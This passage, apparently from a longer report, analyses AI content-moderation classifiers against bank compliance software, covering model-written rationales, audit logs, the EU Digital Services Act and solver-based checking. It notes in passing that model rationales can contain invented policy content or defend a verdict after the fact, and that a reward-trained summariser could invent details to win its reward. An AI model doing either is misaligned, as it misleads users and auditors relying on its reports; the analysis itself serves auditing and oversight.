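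Later evidence, including the speed-limit and bankruptcy experiments and Starling's seven months without a sanctions alert for an individual customer, supports much of the argument. The claim about the financial crisis is harder to assess, because bankers can also take bad risks without compliance software.

Butler and O'Brien agree that mistranslation is a serious problem, but they think shared definitions can largely solve it. Their evidence comes from a two-week trial that the Bank of England and the FCA ran in November 2017, before the longer pilot that tested rules published as code. Legal and financial experts rewrote a reporting rule in a restricted form of English that both people and computers could read. Engineers then linked its terms to anonymised account data from the bank Santander, and the software filled in part of a balance sheet form. When the team changed the rule, the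 software applied the new version without changes to its code.

In the trial, experts wrote the rule and could read the result. This approach answers the complaint that programmers interpret the law well, but it does less to answer the other complaints. Engineers still had to connect the rule to the bank's data, the step that failed at Commonwealth Bank, and a clear rule doesn't stop a manager from trusting a wrong total. The trial covered one reporting task, and Butler and O'Brien's own university took part in it.

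Supervisors have addressed misplaced trust in other ways. Patrick Armstrong, an official at the European Securities and Markets Authority, told firms to "delegate tasks, not responsibility", and New York's annual finding gives a senior person a reason to ask difficult questions. The FCA goes further by planting names, so it can see when a firm misses one, even if the firm's own reports are reassuring.

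With a policy-conditioned classifier, the model interprets the rules instead of the programmer. The model can also write reasons for every verdict, which seems to remove Bamberger's complaint that nobody can see inside the system. But if those reasons are unreliable, they may give people more confidence than a bare label would.

### What a written rationale is worth

OpenAI warns that the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model received. The company put no direct training pressure on the reasoning so that people could study how the model interprets policies.

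For the amoxicillin listing, the model might write that the policy bans unlicensed sellers from selling medicine. The listing does break the policy, but the policy contains nothing about licences. Checking the label would find no error. But if the platform copied the model's explanation into its notice to the seller, he might reply with a copy of his pharmacy licence. OpenAI gives no figure for how often the reasoning contains such inventions.

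*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) examines two ways a rationale can fail. It may misapply the policy, or the verdict may not follow from the rationale. In the second case, a model might write that a post offers an antibiotic for sale, which the rules forbid, and then label the post "safe". Wang and colleagues call this under-enforcement. In over-enforcement, the reasons support allowing the post but the model labels it "unsafe".

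They had another AI model score each rationale on both points and combined the scores:

```
consistency = λ × (reasons fit the policy) + (1 − λ) × (verdict fits the reasons)
```

The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and the scores run up to 10. To train a more consistent classifier, the team had a larger "teacher" model write rationales and kept only those with high scores. They also identified which parts of the network were most involved in writing the reasons and which were most involved in producing the verdict. They then trained the classifier to preserve the relationship between these two sets of parts that they had measured in consistent examples.

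The table gives the results for detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, with models of three and seven billion parameters.

| Training | Consistency, 3B | F1, 3B | Consistency, 7B | F1, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.45 | 56.9% | 8.02 | 69.9% |
| Network training only | 8.53 | 74.1% | 9.13 | 75.9% |
| Selected rationales only | 8.20 | 80.6% | 9.11 | 81.1% |
| Both | 8.86 | 81.0% | 9.39 | 81.6% |

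Training made the models more consistent and more accurate, but the two didn't always rise together. Of the two partly trained 3B models, the less consistent one had the higher F1 by more than six points. The 7B versions had almost equal consistency but differed by five points in F1. An auditor therefore can't conclude from well-argued rationales that the verdicts are right.

The scores are also imprecise. In another comparison in the same paper, the untrained 7B model has the same F1 scores but a consistency of 8.39 instead of 8.02. That 0.37-point difference is larger than the 0.28 points that the network training added to the 7B model trained on selected rationales. Wang and colleagues did not have people check the scores on a large scale, and they acknowledge that the judging model may be biased.

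A deeper problem with using such rationales as evidence is that the teacher model already had the right answer when it wrote them. The classifier therefore learned from reasons that may fit the verdict perfectly without having led to it. SingGuard reports a similar problem, in which the model's reasoning tended to defend its first label.

An auditor can test a stated reason by changing the facts or the rule it depends on. If the rationale relies on the offer to post the medicine, the auditor can remove that offer and rerun the classifier. If the verdict changes, the offer probably mattered. If it stays the same, the price alone may have been enough, or the rationale may have had little to do with the verdict.

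### Verdicts tied to numbered clauses

A rationale is easier to check if the model also has to name the clause that the post breaks. In the marketplace's policy, the ban on offering prescription medicines might be labelled M-1 and the exception for discussing prices M-1a. The model would then return "violation, M-1" before or after its reasons.

A few lines of code can then confirm that the policy sent to the model contained M-1 and copy its exact wording into the record. This catches clauses the model has invented and keeps it from paraphrasing the rule in the notice to the user. The platform can also count flags by clause. If removals under M-1 triple from one week to the next, a reviewer can start by examining those removals.

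A model can cite a real clause that doesn't apply. A model like LPG, which has to give a rule number for every violation, could pick a plausible one after flagging a post because it looks harmful. Deleting the cited clause and running the post again can expose this.

Clause labels have to be permanent. If the marketplace deletes its first rule and renumbers the rest, "rule 1" will refer to the rule on medicines in August's records and the rule on contact lenses in September's. It should instead retire the label M-1 and never reuse it.

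### Running the same post again

An auditor can rerun a bank's automated check on last year's cash deposits and expect the same answer. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same post and policy can produce different text on a second run. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but small differences in hardware arithmetic can sometimes still change the output.

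CaseLaw has an advantage as a record because its list of voting precedents, with their labels and similarity scores, accounts for the verdict. But a language model first summarizes the post, and a change in that summary can change which precedents are retrieved.

Lu and colleagues tested this by having each of four models condense 5,000 posts five times. They counted a post as changed if any later run produced a different set of five closest precedents than the first.

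| Model that condenses the post | Safe posts changed | Unsafe posts changed |
|---|---|---|
| NoteCap, CaseLaw's own model | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 11.6% | 7.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 16.8% | 12.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 22.6% | 17.5% |

These percentages are for changed precedents, and far fewer verdicts may have changed. CaseLaw takes its vote from up to 16 precedents, so replacing one of the top five often doesn't affect the verdict. The percentages also combine four reruns. For Qwen-3.8-Max, a single rerun would change the precedents for between about 6% of the safe posts, if each rerun affected different posts, and 22.6%, if all four affected the same ones.

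Overall accuracy hardly moved, but individual verdicts can change even when the average is steady, as in Spotify's experiment. Qwen-3.8-Max's recall on safe posts had a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points across the five runs (a variance of 0.53).

If a classifier's verdicts can vary between runs, the platform has to store the original output, because a later run may give a different verdict from the one the user received. Suppose a classifier flags a post on 90% of runs. The chance that five runs all agree is 0.9^5 + 0.1^5, or about 59%, so an auditor who runs it five times has about a 41% chance of seeing the verdicts differ.

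The platform also needs to keep the model. A platform that downloads gpt-oss-safeguard can store a copy indefinitely, but one that rents a model over the internet may find a year later that the provider has withdrawn it.

### Reasons and audits under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, gives users a legal right to some of this information. Article 17 requires a service that hosts users' content to give them a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post or suspends an account for breaking the law or the service's terms. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the legal or contractual ground for it, whether software was used to detect the content or make the decision, and how the user can challenge the result. The requirement doesn't cover deceptive commercial content posted in high volumes, such as spam.

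A clause label gives the contractual ground, but the platform still has to explain why the post breaks that clause. "Your listing violates our policy" would not be enough. A better notice would quote M-1 and point to the offer to mail 20 capsules for $15. The platform should check the classifier's full rationale before sending it, because any clause the classifier invented would become part of a legal notice.

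Online platforms, apart from small ones, must also remove personal data from their statements of reasons and send the statements to a public database run by the European Commission. When a user complains, the Act requires qualified staff to supervise how the complaint is decided, so the platform can't leave the decision entirely to the classifier.

The Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditor access to the relevant data and premises. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to set out how it will make them or justify doing something else.

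These audits cover the company's duties under the Act as a whole. An auditor might check whether notices explain decisions properly and whether the published error rates for automated moderation are sound. For either question, the auditor will probably have to sample decisions and trace each one through the company's logs.

### One verdict in the log

The entry below is an invented record for the amoxicillin listing. A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing even a comma in the policy changes its fingerprint, so an auditor can confirm that the stored policy is the one the classifier received.

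```
Decision         48213, 14 September 2026, 10:42:07
Listing          8841907
Text received    "Amoxicillin 500 mg, 20 capsules, box never opened.
                 $15, can post today."
Fields sent      title, description, video captions

Policy           version 14, in force since 1 September 2026
                 fingerprint 7c1e94
Policy owner     head of marketplace policy
Policy tests     run 118, passed 30 August 2026
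Instruction      version 6

Model            gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, fingerprint 90ab3d
Settings         low reasoning, temperature 0, one run

Verdict          violation
Clause           M-1, found in version 14
Exception        M-1a (discussing prices), does not apply
Score            0.97
Threshold        0.90, reasons in memo 31
Rationale        "The seller names a price and offers delivery."
                 (written by the model)

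First action     listing hidden until review
Reviewer         R-207, judged the listing before seeing the verdict
Review           violation, M-1, 11:20
Override         none
Notice           sent 11:21, quotes M-1, mentions automated detection
```

The threshold memo should explain why the team chose 0.90 and which sample it used. If the reviewer had disagreed with the classifier, the entry would keep both verdicts and the reviewer's reason, because overwriting the classifier's verdict would make it look more accurate than it was. The rationale is marked as model-written so that nobody later mistakes it for a moderator's finding.

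The platform should also keep a shorter entry for each post that the classifier passes. Without those entries, an auditor can't draw a sample of missed violations or discover that video captions never reached the model. At two kilobytes each, entries for a million posts a day would take up about 3.7 terabytes over five years, which fits on a single hard drive. The posts are harder to keep, because a user may have a right to have them deleted and some material is illegal to store. In those cases the platform can keep the fingerprint, which lets an auditor confirm that a copy from another source is the same post but can't be used to reconstruct it.

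## Separating the facts from the rule

When a log shows that a check gave a wrong verdict, somebody has to find out which part of the check failed. Compliance software makes this easier by having one part establish the facts, such as the amount, the date and the person, and another apply the rule to them.

In the cash reporting check, only the last few lines apply the $10,000 limit, and the rest of the program establishes the facts. At Commonwealth Bank, only the search for deposits was wrong, so engineers could fix the search without changing the rule. But when a model gives a wrong verdict in PolicyShiftBench, the label alone doesn't show whether the model misread the image or the policy.

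### One description of a trade, many reporting rules

Firms that trade derivatives, such as contracts that swap one interest rate for another, have to report them to regulators in several countries. Their trade association, ISDA, publishes shared code for these reports through Digital Regulatory Reporting, a project separate from the British pilot of the same name. ISDA's *Modelling Guide* describes two layers. The first, the Common Domain Model, is a standard description of a trade, with its parties, product, dates and later changes. The second is the reporting rules, which use facts from this description to determine what goes in each field of a regulator's form.

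Many rules depend on finding the trade inside a longer record. The code that does this is written only once, so a correction to it applies to every report. Rules can also include the passage of law they are based on and, where the passage was unclear, a dated note explaining the working group's choice.

Because the facts have the same format everywhere, much of the code can serve more than one regulator. ISDA (2022) estimated that about 70% of its coded US rules would carry over to Europe, and 90% of the combined US and European code to Asia-Pacific. By November 2025, the code covered eight jurisdictions (ISDA, 2025).

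The drawback of this design is that a rule can use only the facts in the description. ISDA's modellers found that reports needed information that isn't part of a trade, such as which reporting regimes apply to it, so they added a second data type to hold it. An example in the guide compares an event with a list of known kinds and returns "ToDo" if none fits. That at least makes the gap visible, whereas Commonwealth Bank's software did nothing when an account's type was blank.

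Before it extracts a rule from the lender's policy, the checker described in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) checks whether a loan application contains the information the rule needs. A platform could run the same check on the rules in its content policy. For example, a rule against posting someone's home address without their consent depends on whether that person consented, which the post will hardly ever show.

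### Summarize, Judge, Refine

*Summarize, Judge, Refine*, a paper from Meta (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026), divides moderation between two AI models. A content model describes an advertisement in text, and a policy model judges that text against the policy. The policy model never receives the images, video or web page.

Their task was to find ads that mislead users about the linked page. Suppose an ad offers running shoes for $20 and the linked page sells them for $80. The content model writes two summaries of 200 to 400 words, one of what the ad leads people to expect and one of what the page contains. Its instructions forbid it to decide whether the link is misleading. The policy model then applies a policy that requires the page to share the ad's "central topic, offer, or intent".

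If the content model leaves out the $20 price, the policy model gets two descriptions of the same shoes and will probably approve the ad. The refining step is meant to prevent this. For each training ad, the content model writes 16 summaries, the policy model judges each one, and reinforcement learning rewards the summaries that lead to the right verdict. If only those that mention the price do, the content model learns to include it. The policy model then trains on the improved summaries, and the cycle repeats.

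Another model writes altered summaries to train the policy model, such as a page description that contradicts a real ad. Changing a few sentences is much easier than producing a convincing fake video.

The training set had about 120,000 ads, most of them labelled by a larger AI model. The test set had about 2,000, and experts corrected their labels. The last column below follows from the published recall.

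| System | F1, honest ads | F1, misleading ads | Honest ads wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, untrained, with the policy in its prompt | 64.1% | 91.8% | 47.6% |
| One model, fine-tuned on labels | 75.3% | 92.9% | 26.1% |
| One model, trained on its own successful reasoning | 76.2% | 91.0% | 27.7% |
| One model, reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 90.7% | 17.9% |
| Two models, untrained | 64.9% | 92.2% | 48.3% |
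| Two models, only the policy model trained | 74.2% | 92.5% | 26.9% |
| The same, with altered summaries | 74.8% | 92.7% | 26.4% |
| Two models, three rounds of training | 79.3% | 93.7% | 19.5% |
| The same, without any real misleading ads | 78.2% | 93.6% | 22.0% |

Dividing the work between two models barely changed accuracy by itself. With only the policy model trained, the pair did slightly worse than a single fine-tuned model. It outperformed the single model only after refinement, and progress was uneven. F1 on honest ads fell to 72.3% in the second round, then rose to 79.3% in the third. The finished system still flagged about one honest ad in five.

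(The comparison with two of the baselines is doubtful. In seven rows, the published precision and recall imply that about 77% of the weighted test set was misleading. The figures for the models trained on their own reasoning and by reinforcement learning don't fit that share, or any other.)

The policy model in the last row learned about violations only from invented summaries and did nearly as well, so a platform may be able to start enforcing a new rule before it has collected real examples.

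Refining also weakens the separation, because the reward depends on the verdict. A content model that invented a $20 price for a misleading ad would get the same reward as one that reported a real price. Ahmed and colleagues describe a further reward for faithful summaries but didn't use it, because they found it was enough to limit how far the model could drift from its original behaviour. An auditor should still compare some summaries with the ads.

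The content model also learns which details the current policy requires. Suppose the company later bans countdown clocks that restart when the page reloads. If the summaries don't mention clocks, the policy model can't apply the new rule, however clear it is, and engineers have to retrain the content model. The experiments covered a single task and never changed the policy, so they don't show how often this would happen.

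The image moderation system in *VModA* (2025) separates the two jobs less strictly. One of its prompts tells a model to merge ten descriptions of an image, but to name the violated policy instead if any description indicates a violation. The model can then output a hasty judgement from one description in place of the facts that would have corrected it.

### A solver instead of a second model

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a system called Automated Reasoning checks that uses formal logic to apply the rule. It has been generally available since August 2025. Companies use it mainly to check a chatbot's answers about a written policy, such as who can take parental leave.

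AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains the process. Language models first turn the policy document into variables and rules. One rule might be:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

The arrow means "if, then", so anyone who works full time and has been employed for more than 12 months is eligible. People can review the rules in logic or in structured English, trace each one to its source sentence and run test questions.

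Suppose an employee writes that she works full time and has been there for 18 months, and the chatbot tells her she is eligible for parental leave. Several language models translate the exchange into facts (`isFullTime` is true, `tenureMonths` is 18) and a claim (`eligibleForParentalLeave` is true). A solver, a program that works out whether logical statements can all be true together, then tests the claim. It returns "valid" if the claim must be true, "invalid" if it must be false, and "satisfiable" if it could be either. If the result is "satisfiable", the solver also gives one example in which the claim is true and one in which it is false.

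The solver can find possibilities that a language model overlooks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues), the research paper behind the product, describes a park with discounts, credits and a tax. A senior citizen has $35.40, and a chatbot says this isn't enough for a low-season visit. Two Claude models agreed with the chatbot, because the ordinary senior price is $35.75. The solver found that the visitor could get in for $35.34 by buying $15 of credit for $9.

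```
low-season fee                 $50 × 0.75            = $37.50
25% discount, $10 charge       $37.50 × 0.75 + $10   = $38.125
$15 of it paid in credit       $9 + $23.125 cash     = $32.125
10% tax on the expense         $32.125 × 1.10        = $35.34
```

But this depends on how the sentence "A federal tax of 10% applies to the final expense" was translated. If the tax applies to the $38.125 fee instead of to what the visitor spends, the total is $35.94 and the chatbot was right. The solver's arithmetic is correct under either reading, but it can't determine which reading is right.

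### Encoding returns twice

The interpretive choices that divided the copyright coders and the bankruptcy teams therefore come up again when a model translates the policy. An and colleagues found some of them in Ryanair's refund policy. An early sentence rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel if the flight operated. A later part lists exceptions, including passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic translation turned both into absolute rules, so the facts of a passenger denied boarding contradicted the policy. The solver returned "impossible" and identified the two rules, so the reviewers knew where to look. Under the policy, a delay of five hours may also entitle a passenger to a refund, but a person had to decide whether that includes someone who took the flight, because the policy doesn't specify.

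Each statement the system checks needs a translation too. In Amazon Science's *Three challenges in machine-based reasoning*, Byron Cook of AWS imagines a benefit for employees whose contract covers at least 20% of full-time hours. Someone who says, "I spend 20% of my time at work," could be referring to their contract or to how they spend their week. By default, the system accepts a translation only if three models produce translations with the same meaning, and otherwise reports an ambiguity.

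Agreement doesn't help when the policy has no variable for a relevant fact. AWS gives the example of a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the rules have a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether it is genuine, the solver may mark his claim as valid. The system will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated text, so the software that uses the verdict should check that list before acting.

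Researchers have tried to automate the review of translations. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a legal sentence into logic, back into English and into logic again, then test whether the two logical versions are equivalent. A difference reveals an error, but a misreading that appears in both versions goes unnoticed. The system in *interwhen* (2026) proves that its code matches a formal specification, but a person must still confirm that the specification matches the policy.

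AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a tool that changes the rules until they pass the customer's tests. The customer should withhold some tests from the tool, as with worked examples in a content policy.

### What the 99% measures

AWS put its main accuracy figure in the title of its launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). It described the figure as up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). It still advertised the figure in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

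The launch post doesn't explain the measurement. The closest figure in the research paper is 99.4%, but it measures what An and colleagues call soundness, the share of all decisions that are not wrongful approvals. They tested 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each.

| | Answer was right | Answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as valid | 169 | 10 |
| Not approved | 962 | 548 |

The system wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. But it approved only 14.9% of the right answers, and its overall accuracy was 42.4%. A checker that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%, and the paper acknowledges that the measure rewards abstaining. Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as a judge with extended reasoning, approved 622 right answers and 49 wrong ones.

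Nobody had reviewed the translated policies in that test. On the Ryanair policy, several hours of human review raised recall from 25% to 45.5% and cut wrongful approvals from two to none. The Ryanair test had only 62 items, 18 of which should have been rejected, and the reviewers had held out only about a third of the items.

Low recall is tolerable for a chatbot, which can rewrite its answer before anyone sees it. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%. A platform can't keep asking users to reword their posts until the solver can handle them. A check also takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

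### One ticket rule in both designs

The online marketplace has a rule against selling tickets for more than their face value. Suppose a user writes: "Two tickets for Saturday, face value $60 each. I paid a $5 booking fee on each. $130 for the pair."

With a content model and a policy model, the summary might say that the user offers two $60 tickets for $130 and mentions booking fees. The policy model then decides whether $130 is too much. With a solver, the marketplace would first encode the rule:

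```
violatesTicketRule = offersTickets and totalPrice > quantity × faceValue
```

If `faceValue` is 60, the limit is $120 and the listing is a violation. If a translation includes the booking fee, the limit is $130 and the listing is allowed.

The encoding has to specify both when a price is a violation and when it is allowed. If it specifies only that a higher price is a violation, the solver can't prove that a pair for $100 is allowed. The bank's program avoids this problem by filing no report unless the total exceeds the limit.

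| Difficulty | Content model and policy model | Translation and solver |
|---|---|---|
| The user doesn't give the face value | May return a label anyway | Returns "satisfiable", with an example of each outcome |
| Booking fees | May count them in one listing and not in the next | Follows the variable's definition, but translations may differ if it doesn't mention fees |
| The buyer must also take a $40 poster | Can count it if the summary mentions it | Can't count it without a suitable variable |
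| The price is for two tickets | May compare $130 with $60 | Calculates correctly if the translation has the right numbers |
| The marketplace now allows 10% above face value | Needs a new sentence and a test that verdicts change | Needs a change to one line and a rerun of the tests |

### Small questions joined by code

*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) combines the two approaches by turning a policy into a program. Small language models answer narrow questions, simple functions extract exact details, and ordinary code combines the results. For the ticket rule, a model could answer whether the user is offering tickets and whether the price includes anything else, while code multiplies and compares the amounts. A reviewer who finds a wrong verdict can see which answer caused it.

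A strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program. It then invents cases in which the program might depart from the policy, such as by omitting an exception, and revises the program. Without the invented cases, accuracy fell on three of the four test tasks, including a drop from 86.5% to 81.3% in checking AI agents' research plans.

On that task, OpenAI's small gpt-5.4-nano was right 59% of the time with the whole policy in its prompt and 87% with a SCOPE program. The much stronger gpt-5.5 reached 89% without a program, so the division seems to help weak models most. The division also made verdicts more consistent. On a task that required matching a user's message to items on a screen, gpt-5.5 gave different answers across five runs in 37% of cases, compared with 5 to 7% for two cheaper models running SCOPE programs.

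The program is only as good as the strong model's interpretation of the policy. The same model invents the cases and labels them, so a misreading can enter the program without causing any disagreement.

### Matching the design to the policy

When the input is free text or images but people already know how to make the decision, *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) recommends using a model to extract the facts and then applying rules to decide. It also helps if software can check the extraction, for instance by confirming that a quoted phrase occurs in the source. Price limits, lists of banned goods, age limits and counts of repeated posts all fit this description, and a solver or ordinary code can apply them.

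A ban on harassment can't usefully be split into facts and a rule. A programmer could define a variable called `isHarassment` and a rule that any post where it is true is a violation, but the model that sets the variable would have made the whole decision before the solver started. Summarizing a post can also remove context that matters. "The user jokes about a colleague's weight" leaves out whether the colleague had made the same joke a minute earlier. For short posts whose meaning depends on tone, a policy-conditioned classifier should probably judge the original words in the context of the surrounding messages.

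Describing the content first makes more sense for long videos, or for an ad and its web page, because a policy team can test new wording on stored summaries without processing the original content again. Many rules need a mixture. In the marketplace's rule on medicines, code can look up amoxicillin in a list of prescription drugs for the seller's country, while a model decides whether "can post today" is an offer to send it.

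## Differences in authority, liability and evasion

If a bank's software departs from the law, the software is wrong, and neither the bank nor its vendor can change the law to match. A marketplace whose classifier departs from its content policy can correct the classifier, rewrite the policy or do nothing. It also risks less than a bank when it gets a case wrong. Its users can easily keep trying to get around the policy.

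### Who decides what the rule means

*Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Computing Research Association, treats the written regulation as the authoritative source of legal meaning and any coded version as a supporting artifact. It suggests that agencies publish machine-readable versions of important regulations alongside the text, with the text prevailing if the two differ.

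Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes gave the constitutional reason for this in their 2021 report "Legislation as Code". Courts normally decide what a law means after a dispute arises, often over facts that nobody foresaw. If New Zealand's parliament enacted a law as a program, the program would fix one reading in advance. According to the New Zealand Law Foundation's *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021), the three researchers concluded that this would undermine the courts' role and give the government too much power. They thought code could still be useful if it remained subordinate to the written law.

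Laurence Diver argues in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* that if a judge found a gap in a coded law and ruled on it in ordinary language, a programmer would have to interpret the ruling to update the code. That programmer would probably work for the government, so the government would still have the final say.

Barraclough and his colleagues therefore regard code as one interpretation of a law, not a translation of it. So when Commonwealth Bank's search missed deposits with a new transaction code, the bank still had to report them.

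The text's authority doesn't help much if nobody can act on it. Diver cites a Child Poverty Action Group report on Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit that people claim online. The rules built into the system differed from the legislation, and its design prevented staff from using sensible workarounds, such as accepting a claim early when fairness required it. Claimants had to deal with the software even though the statute legally prevailed over it.

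On a platform, one company writes the policy, interprets it, runs the classifier and hears the first appeal. In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the EU enforced the platforms' own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

One clear advantage of this arrangement is that the company can repair a badly written rule quickly. A marketplace could correct a wrong clause number within hours. Chaudhri and colleagues describe a sentence in a US law on tribal casinos that referred to provisions on reporting and withholding taxes but cited the chapter on wagering taxes. Congress passed the law in 1988, and the Supreme Court was still working out what the sentence meant in 2001.

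It could also use the same freedom to hide a mistake. If the classifier keeps flagging complaints about pharmacy prices, which the policy allows, the team could fix the classifier. Unlike a bank, it could instead delete the policy's exception for discussing prices, which would make every one of those flags correct.

The principle that the written text takes precedence over the code therefore has no legal force inside a platform, but it matters more there because only the company can enforce it. The marketplace could require a written reason for each policy edit and have someone other than the classifier's engineers approve the edit. It also has to say which version is authoritative if users see a short public policy while the model receives a longer one.

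The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt warns that lawmakers who draft in code may restrict themselves to rules a computer can handle, even if only the ordinary-language text has legal force. The Spotify team had the same worry about people who write policies for classifiers.

European law limits how freely platforms can moderate content. *Using Terms and Conditions to Apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation* concludes that Article 14 of the Digital Services Act could, in principle, bring rights such as freedom of expression into the relationship between a platform and its users. Since August 2025, very large platforms have also generally had to give media companies reasons and 24 hours to reply before restricting their content under the platform's terms, according to a written answer from the European Commission to the European Parliament. A classifier that immediately blocks a media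 company's posts could therefore put the platform in breach of the law.

### Who answers for a wrong verdict

At 12:36 p.m. on 21 September 2020, OFAC, the US sanctions office, added two customers of MidFirst Bank to its list. The bank's screening vendor checked new customers every day but the whole customer base only once a month. MidFirst had misread the contract and thought the daily check covered everyone, so it didn't learn of the matches for 14 days, during which it processed 34 payments for the two customers. OFAC (2022) found the bank in violation, although the vendor had done what the contract required. It imposed no fine, and counted in the bank's favour that 98% of the money had moved within hours of the listing. (A nightly check of every customer would have missed that money too.)

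The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* states the general principle that a bank is as responsible for work it hands to another company as for work done by its own staff.

Platforms face less legal pressure than companies that automate regulatory compliance. In the United States, a 1996 law, Section 230, has long protected platforms from most lawsuits over what users post and what the platform removes. A seller who wrongly loses a $15 listing will usually have to appeal to the marketplace, whereas thousands of people could sue TransUnion over false sanctions alerts. The marketplace also can't easily pass the blame to the developer of its moderation model, since OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss-safeguard under a licence that gives no warranty.

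Users in the EU have more options. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a platform must reverse a decision without undue delay if a complaint shows that it was wrong. It must also tell the user about independent dispute bodies. The article bans platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone, but doesn't specify how closely a person must review them. In January 2026, the European Parliament question *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) asked the Commission how it enforces the ban.

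Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them under the Act, according to the European Commission. Far fewer disputes reach an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest, checks whether decisions by six social media services followed the services' own policies. It received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

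| What the platform did | Disputes decided after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Left up content that a user had reported | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

People mainly appeal when they think they have a case, so these percentages don't mean that platforms get most decisions wrong. In an invented example, a platform removes 10,000 posts, 500 of them by mistake. Half of the wronged users appeal, along with 2% of the others. Mistaken removals then make up 250 of the 440 appeals, or 57%, but only 5% of all removals.

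```
appeals against mistakes:           500 × 50%    = 250
appeals against correct removals:   9,500 × 2%   = 190
share overturned:                   250 / 440    = 57%
```

More than half of the appeals succeed, although only 5% of the removals were wrong. The figures also don't show how policy-conditioned classifiers perform, because Appeals Centre Europe doesn't separate decisions by the kind of software or person that made them.

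The centre found for the user by default in 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions because the platform never supplied the content. Most of these cases concerned suspended accounts. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the offending post, even when the user had provided all the agreed details. A log that stored the post with the verdict would have prevented some of these failures, so platforms need audit trails more than their lighter liability suggests.

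Winning a dispute may also achieve little, because the centre's decisions aren't binding and take 65 days on average, and platforms don't consistently say whether they have carried them out. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, uses 2025 data from several such bodies and also identifies platforms' participation and information-sharing as constraints on the system.

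### Whether a prompt can govern a community

If nobody outside can reliably correct a platform's mistakes, its own process matters more. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue on technical and social grounds that a company or community can't create a fair process merely by giving its rules to a language model.

A policy in a prompt is only one of several instructions a model receives. The model's developer has usually given it others, which take priority. Suppose a support group for people recovering from self-harm allows members to describe their injuries. Even if the group writes this permission clearly, the model may follow its developer's more cautious instructions. The group has only added a request to instructions it can't fully see, though it may believe it has set a rule.

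Besides applying written rules, moderators argue about hard cases, notice when a word has changed its meaning and revise the guidelines. If volunteers hand routine decisions to a model, they may lose the knowledge they need to write good rules. Members may also lose influence, especially if the moderators keep the prompt secret. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist people's decisions or supplement their deliberation, since a model can't take responsibility for what it decides.

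One argument for automated moderation is that people can't review every post on a large platform. At two minutes per post, reviewing a million posts a day once each would take about 4,200 people working eight-hour days. A classifier can classify a post in under a second, and a change to its policy can take effect the same day.

The case for consistency is weaker. A single model can be more consistent than a team of tired moderators, but different models interpret the same rule differently, and small edits to a policy can change verdicts on unrelated posts. A model can also misinterpret a rule the same way every time, though that mistake is easier to find and correct than 200 moderators' separate habits.

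Neumann and colleagues argue for their conclusion without running an experiment or measuring how much expertise volunteers lose. It also fits some communities better than others. A volunteer can review a hobby forum's 30 doubtful posts a day in about an hour, so the forum has little reason to let a model decide alone. A very large platform can't realistically involve a person in every decision, but people can still decide appeals, be responsible for the policy and judge a random sample of posts before they see the model's verdicts. Judging the sample would also preserve some of the moderators' knowledge.

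Banks already work roughly this way. Software raises alerts, and people decide what to report. The compliance lesson about human responsibility therefore still applies, and the argument makes it more urgent where the classifier acts without review.

### Splitting deposits and rewording posts

The $10,000 threshold for cash reports in the United States is public, so anyone who wants to avoid a report knows how. The aggregation rule catches a person who splits the cash between two branches of one bank on the same day, but not someone who uses several banks.

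In 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf brought $100,000 in cash to a Reno casino to pay part of a $160,000 debt. He didn't want anyone to report the cash, so he went from bank to bank, with the casino's help, buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. Congress had made it a crime in 1986 to split transactions to avoid a report, whatever the source of the money. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the government hadn't proved that he knew the splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors still have to prove that a person meant to avoid the report.

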